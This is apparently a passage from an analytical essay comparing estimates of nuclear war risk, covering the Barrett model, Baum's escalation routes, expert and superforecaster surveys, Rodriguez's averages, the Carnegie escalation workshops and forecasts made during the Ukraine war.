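### Why a crisis day is so much more dangerous

In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the average crisis rate is 2.7 percent a year and the average crisis lasts 21.5 days, so crises take up about 0.16 percent of the time. Yet they account for half of the mean risk, which fell from 2 percent to 1 percent when Barrett and colleagues ruled out launches in calm periods.

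A risk of 1 percent spread over 0.57 days is about 1.7 percent per crisis day, and an equal risk spread over the rest of the year is less than 0.003 percent per calm day, so a crisis day is about 640 times as dangerous. With the medians, crises carry about a third of the risk and the ratio falls to roughly 320. Barrett and colleagues round their results to one digit, so neither ratio is precise, but both are in the hundreds. Hellman estimated by judgment that the worst month of 1962 held more than 10 percent of all the risk in sixty-six years, which would make it at least 79 times as dangerous as an average month.

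Leaders' greater willingness to launch explains little of this, since the probability that they launch rises only from one third to one half. The bigger change in the model is that a warning needs less evidence in a crisis. In calm periods, both satellites and radar have to indicate an attack. The nuclear scholar Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, found that the American command in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of these were enough. In a crisis the intelligence already pointed toward war, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough. Even losing contact with a sensor could count as a sign of attack, because the enemy might have sabotaged it.

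The model may overstate how dangerous crises are. Its mean crisis risk of 1 percent a year, divided by its crisis rate of 2.7 percent a year, implies about 0.4 launches per crisis. That is near the top of Hellman's range for nuclear use from all causes, and the one crisis the estimate is based on did not lead to a launch. If leaders would launch in response to one false alarm in twenty instead of one in two, the crisis risk would fall tenfold, to 0.1 percent a year. The gap in risk between crisis days and calm days would also shrink, unless leaders were also less willing to launch in calm periods.

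### Fourteen routes to war

Both models cover only some of the ways a nuclear war could start. Baum and colleagues tried to list them all and found 14. In six, a state deliberately strikes first after tensions escalate. The escalation can start from a crisis short of war, a proxy war or a direct conventional war, and in each case it can be intentional or not. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. A technical fault or human error may have caused a false alarm, or a military exercise or harmless event may have looked like an attack. The state could also mistake a nuclear explosion from an accident, a terrorist bomb or an unauthorized launch for the start of a war.

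Baum and colleagues describe a state as attacking when its inclination to use nuclear weapons passes a threshold. The inclination rises and falls with the threats the state sees. The threshold depends on things like its leaders' attitudes and whether it has small nuclear weapons. Outsiders know neither level exactly, so the probability of war is the chance that the inclination is above the threshold. This is a useful way to picture the decision, but nobody can measure either quantity.

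Baum and colleagues give no probabilities because they think their estimates would involve too much guesswork and probably be badly wrong. Barrett and colleagues' model, the most detailed of those with numbers, leaves out all six routes that involve a deliberate first strike, including the ones most like the failed bargains between AI systems that Torges describes.

### Missing routes and linked failures

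Leaving a route out of the model treats its probability as zero. The National Academies committee therefore advises analysts to include every class of scenario they can think of, to avoid underestimating the risk. But they can't include routes they don't know about. An American drawing a fault tree in 1963 would have had no reason to include nuclear torpedoes, or the Soviet convoy that took a nuclear cruise missile toward the American base at Guantánamo Bay on October 26, 1962. One of the convoy's vehicles fell into a ravine, and some of the soldiers at first thought they were under attack.

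Barrett and colleagues accept that missing routes may make their total too low. They also think some inputs are too high, including the crisis rate, which relies heavily on Cold War data. Nobody knows which error is larger.

Treating linked events as independent can be an equally serious mistake. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. But suppose each fails half the time in crises, which take up 0.16 percent of the time, and slightly less than 1 percent of the time otherwise. Each still fails 1 percent of the time overall, but both fail together about once in 2,000 times, which is about five times as often as multiplying the two averages would suggest.

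Barrett and colleagues avoid part of this problem by modeling crises and calm periods separately. Within each, they still assume that false alarms arrive at a constant rate, do not affect one another, and do not cause crises. Real crises can violate these assumptions. In October 1962, American fighters over Alaska carried nuclear missiles because of the alert, so the crisis had made a lost spy plane more dangerous. One side's response to a false alarm could also set off alarms on the other side. Such links can sometimes reduce the risk, for example if one false alarm makes operators more skeptical of the next. Analysts can account for these links by making each probability conditional on what has already happened, as a second National Academies report recommended in 2024. But each new condition requires another estimate, usually for a situation that has rarely or never occurred.

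### What the models are good for

The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that there is a "fundamental lack of direct evidence" about nuclear war. It doubted that estimating the overall risk would help policymakers much, but thought step-by-step analysis could help with narrower problems. It also suggested that estimating how much one option changes the risk may be more useful than estimating the total risk.

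Barrett and colleagues' results show why comparisons can be more reliable. They estimated what would happen if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to decide. The median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, or from 0.3 to 0.03 percent in the version of the model where launches happen only in crises. In that version, halving leaders' willingness to launch would halve the risk both with and without the change, so the proportional benefit would stay about the same. The comparison therefore depends much less on leaders' willingness to launch, which is the input with the least evidence. It still depends on the rest of the model being roughly right, and Barrett and colleagues warn that one side might exploit the other's trust in the arrangement to launch a surprise attack from close range.

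American officials mostly use risk analysis in this limited way. The second National Academies report found that the government had often applied it to particular parts of the nuclear problem, but had rarely used it to address the overall risk of nuclear war. Scouras judges that no single approach can estimate the likelihood of nuclear war in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the book that contains Hellman's 2021 chapter. The 2023 committee found that analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on for some parts of the problem.

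## Long-range estimates from expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Every model of nuclear war includes some numbers based on judgment. Surveys and forecasting tournaments instead ask people directly how likely a war is. The respondents are usually nuclear policy specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments.

### The 2024 survey

Williams and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys between March and August 2024. They asked 110 experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median answer was 5 percent.

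| Group | Median chance by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Median per year | Middle half per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% | 0.05% to 0.97% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.007% to 0.11% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.50% | 0.05% to 2.0% |

The yearly figures assume the same risk in each of 21 years. The experts disagreed with one another more than they disagreed with the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave estimates of 1 percent or less, and another quarter gave 18.5 percent or more.

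Williams and colleagues report medians because a few extreme answers hardly affect them. But a median stays the same no matter how far above it the higher answers are. The quartiles alone imply that the experts' average was at least 6 percent, and it was probably well above that, since the standard deviation was 18.4 percentage points.

Williams and colleagues recruited experts by emailing 514 specialists and advertising through professional networks. They also asked people to nominate two colleagues who would mostly agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would mostly disagree. Experts needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 qualified and 110 finished the first of two questionnaires. The members of the public had joined earlier studies through Facebook advertisements, and they filled in a shorter version.

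The median expert spent about 7.5 hours on the questionnaires, and the median superforecaster about 13. Few of the experts came from Eastern Europe or East Asia, partly because the survey was only in English. Most worked at universities or think tanks rather than in government or the military. Experts with government ties tended to give lower forecasts and those in advocacy groups higher ones, but the groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance.

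Respondents with high forecasts cited conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Those with low forecasts cited the absence of nuclear war since 1945, the fear of retaliation and better safety mechanisms. Some added that killing 10 million people would probably take a large exchange aimed at major cities.

Much of the evidence experts use also goes into counts and models. An expert who cites the years without nuclear war since 1945 is informally doing the Bayesian calculation. So if a survey's median is close to an estimate from the historical record, it does not independently confirm that estimate.

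The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of five, but the two groups disagreed much less about what would change it. If fighting between Russia and the United States killed more than 500 people in a year, the median expert's forecast would rise by a factor of 3.1 and the median superforecaster's by a factor of 2.8. Williams and colleagues also described six policies, including a secure network for leaders to talk during a crisis. The median expert thought all six together would cut the risk by 50 percent, and the median superforecaster said 42 percent. Both groups could be wrong, but their agreement fits the pattern in Barrett and colleagues' model, where changes in risk depended less on guesswork than the total risk did.

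Even careful respondents found these questions hard. If learning that an event will happen would lower your forecast of a catastrophe, learning that it won't happen should raise it. Williams and colleagues discarded forecasts that broke this kind of rule or contradicted the respondent's written reasons. These made up fewer than 5 percent of the forecasts, but 50 of the 151 experts and superforecasters had at least one discarded.

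Nobody can score forecasts for 2045 yet, so Williams and colleagues asked all participants to guess the experts' median forecast and ranked them by how close they came, a method called reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters guessed more accurately than the experts. The experts' own forecasts had a median of 2 percent among the most accurate third of guessers, 0.5 percent among the middle third, and 25 percent among the least accurate third.

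This could be a reason to discount the highest forecasts, or it could mean only that people with unusual views overestimate how many others share them. Experts who were better at guessing the median expert forecasts of events before 2030 generally gave higher forecasts of catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which carried out the 2024 survey with Open Nuclear Network, also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields, earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

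Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of the benefits and dangers of research, reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The medians below come from the last stage, after participants had seen one another's forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

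| Event caused by nuclear weapons | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4% |
| | 13 nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| | 45 experts in other fields | 1.4% | 4% | 8% |
| | 478 members of the public | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 88 superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
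| | 13 nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| | 478 members of the public | 1% | 1% | 2% |

(The public answered a separate survey and took no part in the discussions. Williams and colleagues count 12 nuclear experts instead of 13.)

After months of argument, the nuclear experts' median forecast for 2100 was still twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and seven times theirs for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is about 1 in 15 for the nuclear experts and about 1 in 54 for the superforecasters.

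The institute suggests the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Nuclear winter is the cooling and crop failure that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would.

Participants also argued about base rates. The most common answer was that a catastrophe had never happened, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two cases in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate tenfold or more. Participants with higher forecasts tended to give more weight to Cold War near misses, and several teams admitted that any adjustment for near misses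 was subjective.

Williams and colleagues converted the catastrophe forecasts to yearly figures, which are almost the same for every period, at 0.11 to 0.12 percent for the nuclear experts and 0.05 to 0.06 percent for the superforecasters. Uncertainty about the yearly risk should make these figures fall over longer periods. Many participants may have projected one yearly rate forward, or they may have expected later decades to be more dangerous, which would offset the fall.

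The superforecasters' answers in 2022 and 2024 are hard to reconcile. In 2022 their median estimate for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, was 0.063 percent a year up to 2050. In 2024 their median estimate for one that kills at least 10 million was 0.048 percent a year. Any disaster that meets the first threshold also meets the second, so the 2024 figure should have been higher, probably much higher.

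The mismatch may partly reflect differences between the two panels and the widespread fear in the fall of 2022 that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. It may also mean that people respond only weakly to the size of the disaster in the question. The experts did at least give the larger disaster a lower median probability (0.12 percent) than the smaller one (0.24 percent).

### Surveys from 1988 to 2015

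In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who popularized the idea of superforecasters, asked experts and interested laypeople about nuclear war. Senator Lugar's survey followed in 2005. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2015, the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, polled academics, former military officers and political risk specialists from several countries.

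| Survey | Event | Period | Respondents | Chance over the period | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat, beyond a warning shot | 50 years | 11 experts | 29% | 0.68% |
| Tetlock, 1997 | The same | 50 years | 23 laypeople | 30% | 0.71% |
| Lugar, 2005 | A nuclear attack anywhere, including by terrorists | 10 years | 79 experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Nuclear wars kill at least 1 million people | To 2100 | Experts | About 30% | 0.39% |
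| PS21, 2015 | Nuclear war kills more people than World War II | 20 or 25 years | 50 experts | 5% or 6.8% | 0.2% to 0.45% |

Accounts of PS21's results differ. Williams and colleagues give the median estimate as 5 percent over 25 years in one place and 6.8 percent by 2030 in another, and convert the latter to 0.45 percent a year. PS21's report gives the period as both 20 and 25 years, and Rethink Priorities suspects the report contains several typing errors.

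The report seems to have swapped some of its means and medians. It describes most medians as lower than the means, as expected when a few people give very high answers, but in its table most medians are higher. The numbers labeled as means are also rounder, which is more typical of medians. So 5 percent is probably the true median, which works out to 0.26 percent a year over 20 years or 0.20 percent a year over 25.

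Lugar's survey has other problems. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that the 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Only 18 respondents chose the most common range, 1 to 9 percent, and a second cluster chose 50 to 59 percent. Lugar's office did not collect the respondents' assumptions or reasoning, so nobody can tell why they differed. Scouras attributes the spread partly to poor survey methods. That may be right, but Williams and colleagues used much better methods and their experts still disagreed widely.

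No nuclear attack happened in the ten years after Lugar's survey, but this is only weak evidence against the median forecast of 20 percent. The chance of no attack was 80 percent if that forecast was right and 98 percent if the true figure was 2 percent. Someone who had thought 20 percent and 2 percent equally likely to be right should now be about 55 percent confident in the lower figure.

A decade without a nuclear attack is stronger evidence against higher forecasts. Scouras lists a 2007 estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin, who put the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack on an American or European city at 20 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding an attack was 11 percent over ten years and 1.4 percent over the 19 years to 2026.

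### Rodriguez's average

With so many estimates available, it is tempting to average them. Luisa Rodriguez did so in the 2019 post for Rethink Priorities. The result was 1.1 percent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for a war between the United States and Russia. The averages appear to combine these figures:

| Average | Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear war: 1.1% | Historical record | Nuclear weapons used in war, counting 1945 | 1.4% |
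| | Sandberg and Bostrom | Nuclear wars kill at least 1 million people | 0.39% |
| | Lugar | A nuclear attack anywhere | 2.21% |
| | Superforecasters, 2018 | A state's nuclear attack kills someone before 2021 | 0.40% |
| US-Russia war: 0.38% | Barrett and colleagues | A launch on a false alarm | 0.9% |
| | PS21 | A nuclear exchange between the two countries | 0.24% |
| | Superforecasters, 2018 | A state's nuclear attack kills someone in Russia before 2021 | 0.01% |

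Averaging works when several people estimate the probability of the same event, because their errors may partly cancel, but these sources cover different events. Suppose one forecaster gives 2 percent a year for any hostile nuclear explosion and another gives 0.1 percent for a war that kills a billion people. If both are right, the average of 1.05 percent is too low for the first event and too high for the second.

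Lugar's survey accounts for half of the sum of the estimates that Rodriguez averaged to get 1.1 percent, although most of its respondents expected terrorists to carry out the attack. Without it, the average falls to 0.73 percent. Rodriguez also used Sandberg and Bostrom's figure as an estimate for any nuclear war, assuming that such a war would almost always kill at least a million people. That assumption would be wrong for a war involving only a few small weapons used against ships or troops.

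Barrett and colleagues' 0.9 percent covers only false alarms, so anyone who accepts it should put the risk of a US-Russia nuclear war from all causes at 0.9 percent or more. Averaging it with two lower figures produced the 0.38 percent, which is below that minimum. Rodriguez included the 0.9 percent in the belief that most of the risk of such a war comes from accidents. That figure is also the model's median, and using the mean of 2 percent instead would raise the average to 0.75 percent.

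The lowest figure in the table covers a short period. In 2018, superforecasters at the company Good Judgment gave a 1 percent chance that a state's nuclear attack would kill someone before 2021. They gave a 3 percent chance that, if that happened, such an attack would kill someone in Russia. Multiplying the two gives 0.03 percent over the whole period, or about 0.01 percent a year. Rodriguez warns that these forecasts reflect the politics of those few years.

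Comparing the two averages creates a further error by suggesting that about a third of the risk of nuclear war comes from the United States and Russia. That fraction depends on which figures went into each average, and no source in the table estimates it. In the 2024 survey, which addressed this more directly, the median expert gave a 20 to 25 percent chance that Russia and NATO would be the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe if one happened by 2045. Multiplying this by 0.24 percent a year gives roughly 0.05 percent a year for a war between Russia and NATO that kills more than 10 million people.

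Rodriguez calls the averages "deceptively precise" and says formal Bayesian updating would have been better, but there was no time for it. That method would still require deciding how the event each source covers relates to the one being estimated. This means estimating what share of the risk in Lugar's survey came from states, and how many nuclear wars would kill fewer than the million people specified in Sandberg and Bostrom's.

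### Why experts give higher forecasts than superforecasters

One explanation is that people who fear nuclear war are more likely to make a career of studying it. Another is that experts often imagine how a war might start, which can make it seem more likely. Both may be true, but neither fully explains the 2022 results, because experts in other fields gave forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe at least as high as the nuclear experts', although their forecasts of extinction were lower. These experts had also chosen to work on subjects related to catastrophe, so a general tendency to worry could still partly explain the results.

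Superforecasters also give lower figures than people with no special knowledge. The public's median in 2024 was ten times theirs, and the laypeople Tetlock asked in 1997 gave almost the same answer as his experts. So it may be more useful to ask why superforecasters' estimates are so low.

Williams and colleagues asked both groups whether nuclear deterrence is fragile or robust and whether a first nuclear strike would lead to more strikes, and found no statistically significant difference in their answers. The groups seem to hold similar general views but give different probabilities, so the gap between their estimates isn't due to one group having more faith in deterrence.

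Part of the difference may come from how people use small numbers. In the 2022 tournament, the public put the chance of extinction at 1 percent both by 2030 and by 2050, which suggests that many people treat 1 percent as the smallest possible answer. Scouras noticed that personal estimates of nuclear risk tend to cluster at 1 or 50 percent. Superforecasters are comfortable with answers like 0.001 percent. The nuclear experts were also comfortable with small numbers, giving 0.02 percent for extinction by 2030, so this explanation fits the public's answers better than the experts'.

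Disagreement about nuclear winter cannot fully explain the gap between the groups either. It is consistent with the sevenfold difference on extinction, but the groups' 2024 estimates also differed by a factor of five for a disaster that kills 10 million people, which a large exchange could do without changing the climate. The 2022 medians were almost equal for a much smaller event, a single nuclear explosion that kills more than 1,000 people by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 4 percent and the nuclear experts' was 4.5 percent, though only four nuclear experts answered that question.

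The biggest factor may be forecasters' habit of starting from how often something has happened and staying close to that figure. This works well on tournament questions, which usually cover a few months, because most dramatic events that could happen in that time don't. It is less clear that the habit suits an event that has happened once or never, when the forecast covers a period long enough for governments, weapons and alliances to change.

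### Whether skill on short questions carries over

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. Studies of longer forecasts have mostly used easier subjects with plenty of data, such as economic growth or defense spending.

Very small probabilities are also hard to test. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain hundreds of times a year can check whether it rains on about 30 percent of those days. Checking a forecaster's use of 0.05 percent would take thousands of similar questions. A forecaster can be excellent at distinguishing 20 percent from 40 percent and have no demonstrated skill at distinguishing 0.05 percent from 0.24 percent.

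The disagreement between the groups will be hard to settle. If no nuclear catastrophe occurs by 2045, that will favor the superforecasters' median over the experts' by only 99 to 95. At the two groups' yearly rates, it would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe to favor the superforecasters by twenty to one. A catastrophe before 2045 would favor the experts by five to one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from 2022 whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over experts on forecasts for 2045, but it does not show that the experts are right about nuclear war, because the questions covered many subjects and shorter periods.

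The superforecasters did worse on AI, where things changed quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts of how well language models would do on several tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the experts had given the actual result a 25 percent chance and the superforecasters 7.2 percent. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the experts had given it 21.4 percent and the superforecasters 9.3 percent, as one would expect if the superforecasters assumed too little change. Assuming little change has so far worked for forecasts about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 1.5 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and the median nuclear expert gave 2 percent. No explosion did, but this is only weak evidence in the superforecasters' favor because the two forecasts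 were half a percentage point apart.

Metaculus' *Nuclear Risk Tournament* (2021), run for Rethink Priorities, put questions that would resolve by January 2024 in one competition and questions about 2030, 2035 and 2050 in another. Comparing the two could show whether people who do well on the short-range questions give higher or lower long-range forecasts, but not whether those long-range forecasts are accurate. Williams and colleagues also included some questions that resolve in 2026, so another partial check should soon be possible.

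Old forecasts sometimes reappear in new publications. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* warned of a "non-zero risk" of human extinction this century from nuclear war and from the malicious use of AI. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the commission's extinction forecasts to the 2022 tournament. The forecasts were four years old by then, and because they came from the tournament, the commission's agreement with it is not evidence that either is right.

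## Estimates of how a given crisis would escalate

Long-range surveys average over calm and dangerous years. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a commenter on a forecast by Samotsvety (2022) objected to starting from such an average. The commenter argued that airlines cancel few flights, but someone who knows there is a winter storm around the airport should ask how often airlines cancel flights in winter storms.

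The chance of war given a crisis is also more informative about bargaining than a yearly average is. A crisis every five years with a 1 percent chance of war gives the same annual probability as a crisis every fifty years with a 10 percent chance, but governments in the first case are far better at resolving crises peacefully. Torges worries about what two AI systems do once they are in a standoff. The closest nuclear equivalent is therefore a conditional probability, like the odds Kennedy gave for 1962, although such figures can also include the risk of false alarms and unauthorized launches.

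Governments also need estimates of how likely a given crisis is to escalate. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, argued in April 2023 that US decisions about arming Ukraine already depended on unstated guesses about escalation. Helping Ukraine try to retake Crimea could be reasonable if the attempt carried a 0.01 percent chance of Russian nuclear use, but it would be much harder to justify at 10 percent. Acton doubted that anyone could usefully estimate the chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia over the next fifty years.

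### The Carnegie workshops

The Carnegie Endowment, where Acton works, ran three one-day workshops on escalation in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. The first was about a conflict between the United States and North Korea, the second about Russia and the third about China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. One attended two workshops and another attended all three.

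Each workshop used four invented crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. In one, the United States and South Korea announce plans to station American nuclear warheads in South Korea. North Korea fires missiles at allied aircraft during an exercise, and the allies destroy the missile battery, killing 12 soldiers. North Korea then attacks an air base and kills 13 people.

Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from each stage to the next. They could also add jumps that skipped stages, such as an alert followed directly by American nuclear use. They discussed how escalation might happen but kept their numbers private so that nobody would anchor on anyone else's.

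The table shows the ladder, with two made-up examples of how the chance of reaching each stage shrinks when there are no jumps.

| Stage | Chance of getting this far if each step is 10% likely | If each step is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 25 people have died | Certain | Certain |
| 1. Another 100 people die | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
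| 3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 5. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

If two estimates of the probability of each step differ by a factor of ten, the resulting estimates of reaching stage 5 differ by a factor of 100,000, because the difference compounds over five steps. Smaller differences compound too. A 50 percent probability for each step gives a 3.1 percent chance of reaching stage 5, while 25 percent for each step gives 0.1 percent.

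A crisis can also skip steps on the escalation ladder, and a single such jump can contribute more to the chance of an outcome than step-by-step escalation does. Suppose the person in the 10 percent column also sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that the adversary goes straight from the initial crisis to attacking a US state. The total chance of that attack rises from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000, and the jump accounts for about 91 percent of it.

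### Twenty orders of magnitude

For one of the China crises, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching stage 5 differed by a factor of 10²⁰. The Carnegie Endowment illustrates the gap by imagining that the crisis happens once every second. The average wait for nuclear strikes on the United States would then be 11 seconds under the highest estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under the lowest.

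Multiplying the probabilities of each step widens the gap, but the underlying disagreement is still huge. If both people had used five equal steps, the first would have put each step at about 62 percent and the second at about 1 in 15,000. Some of the range has little practical meaning, though, since people who give one chance in ten billion and one in a quadrillion both think the event is practically impossible. The Carnegie Endowment had hoped to learn which adversaries and which kinds of crisis were most dangerous, but the estimates varied too much for any comparison to be statistically significant.

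Participants also disagreed about how a crisis would reach all-out war. The ladder allows sixteen routes to stage 5, and on average a participant's estimates implied a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out war would come by the route they considered most likely. But participants were split among at least five most likely routes for every crisis, and as many as eight for some. In one North Korean case, a participant was 99.999 percent sure that an all-out war would come by a direct jump, while another was certain it would come one step at a time.

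This confidence surprised the Carnegie Endowment, because the same people had stressed in discussion how hard escalation is to predict. Some of it may come from the arithmetic. When the chances of each route differ by factors of ten or a hundred, the largest makes up most of the total, even if the person estimating them had no strong view about the route. Anyone who added no jumps also automatically gave the step-by-step route 100 percent.

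About two thirds of responses implied that escalation could stop after the first use of a nuclear weapon. In these responses, a crisis was more likely to end at stage 3 than at stage 4, and at stage 4 than at stage 5. This optimism could be slight. Someone who expected 36 percent of nuclear conflicts to end at stage 3, 33 percent at stage 4 and 31 percent at stage 5 would count as an optimist, even though that last 31 percent would reach American soil.

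Stage 3 also included any nuclear explosion outside the adversary's own territory, even a test over the ocean. Participants generally thought a test or demonstration was the most likely first use, and that the United States probably wouldn't respond to one with a nuclear weapon. Their optimism is therefore weak evidence of what would follow a nuclear attack on a city or an army.

They also disagreed on whether the original dispute would still matter after first use. Some expected the fight for survival to make it irrelevant. In 18 of the 39 sets of answers, the view on whether escalation could be contained was the same for all four crises, and in the other 21 it varied.

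Expertise made no detectable difference to the estimates, although nuclear specialists had given higher long-range forecasts than superforecasters in the surveys. The two results are compatible because the groups' yearly medians differed about fivefold, a gap that would be almost impossible to detect among a dozen or so people whose answers differ by many factors of ten.

Results from the workshops agreed more closely about which steps matter most. The Carnegie Endowment calculated how much the chance of stage 5 would fall if a given step became 1 percent less likely. The last three steps of the ladder had the largest effect on average, partly because many routes pass through them. But when the organizers asked for practical ways to make these steps less likely, participants often struggled to think of any.

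Preventing early nuclear alerts looked more feasible. Participants' estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance it would do so before 100 people had died.

### London, March 2022

In March 2022, the war in Ukraine prompted eight forecasters working with Samotsvety to estimate the chance that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear explosion in the next month. Their combined estimate was 24 in a million.

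Carnegie Endowment reports that the individual answers differed by seven orders of magnitude. Samotsvety's own post gives a range from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million, which is closer to six. Without the highest and lowest answers, the range was 7 to 61 in a million.

The extreme answers also affected the combined estimate, which was 3.1 in a million with them included. Samotsvety used a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to low answers. If one of eight forecasters divides their estimate by a million, the geometric mean falls by a factor of 5.6, whereas an ordinary average of eight equal estimates would fall by an eighth.

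Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America, replied with a forecast about 15 times as high.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia fight a nuclear war that kills someone in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, a well-informed resident has not escaped | 25% | 70% |
| If so, that person dies | 78% | 78% |
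| All four | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

The two sides nearly agreed about the chance of nuclear war and disagreed mostly about what would happen after one began. Scoblic put the chance of a conventional war between NATO and Russia in the next year at 5 percent, and the chance that such a war would turn nuclear at 25 percent, which gives a 1.25 percent chance of nuclear war.

Scoblic objected that an 18 percent estimate for an attack on London implied confidence that escalation could probably be controlled, which strategists have disputed since the early Cold War. With so little evidence, Scoblic thought 50 percent was a reasonable starting point, and went higher because each side would have reasons to strike before losing its weapons. Samotsvety's forecasters answered that ignorance doesn't always mean 50 percent. If the conflict could end in four ways, one of which was an attack on London, complete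 ignorance would suggest 25 percent.

Scoblic replied that the answer depends on how one divides the outcomes. Splitting "the war stays in Ukraine" into several smaller outcomes would make an attack on London look less likely without adding any evidence. This seems right, and it also applies to Scoblic's 50 percent, which treats escalation and containment as the only two outcomes. Scoblic also quotes Acton as unable to estimate the probability of nuclear use even to the nearest order of magnitude.

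Forecasts for a broader question used more similar methods but still combined different kinds of war. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports that 13 experienced forecasters gave a median chance of 0.35 percent for a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia before 2023, with each side launching at least 100 warheads. They thought a false alarm or accident was a more likely cause than a clash between NATO and Russian troops that escalated step by step. If so, step-by-step escalation, the route that most resembles a failed bargain, accounted for less than half of the 0.35 percent.

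### Kherson, autumn 2022

By late September, Ukrainian troops were advancing, and American officials received a much more alarming estimate. Journalist Bob Woodward's book *War* reports that US intelligence saw a 50 percent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in the city of Kherson. The Associated Press article *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* describes the warnings that the US then sent to Russia. It reports that an American official confirmed that intelligence reports had pointed to a greater risk of nuclear use, but it does not report any confirmation of the 50 percent figure.

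People often repeat the 50 percent figure without its condition, that Russian forces were encircled at Kherson. CBS News' *Bob Woodward on "War"* loosens the condition to a Russian retreat that turned into a rout. A passage in *Excerpts From 'War'* and the headline *US Thought Risk of Russia Using a Nuclear Weapon Was at 50%* give no condition at all. If the chance of encirclement was one in five, this scenario added only 10 percentage points to the overall risk. Woodward also writes that the assessment had risen from 5 to 10 to 50 percent. Unless the earlier figures carried the same condition, part of that rise may reflect a change in the question.

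Other forecasts from the same weeks were lower. In October, a panel from the Swift Centre, writing for UnHerd (2022), gave a 9 percent chance of a hostile nuclear explosion in Europe by the end of April 2023, or about 1.3 percent a month. If Ukraine retook the city of Melitopol, the panel put the risk over the following month at 5.1 percent, but at only 1.2 percent if Russia lost all of Donetsk and Luhansk. Some forecasters reasoned that by then Russia would have lost the war and a nuclear weapon would come too late to help.

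Three weeks later, the panel lowered its estimate from 9 percent to 4 percent because Russia seemed committed to fighting with conventional weapons. In the Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*, the panel estimated a 5 percent chance that a first use would lead within 90 days to a war between the United States and Russia that killed at least a million people. Individual estimates ranged from 0.25 to 10 percent.

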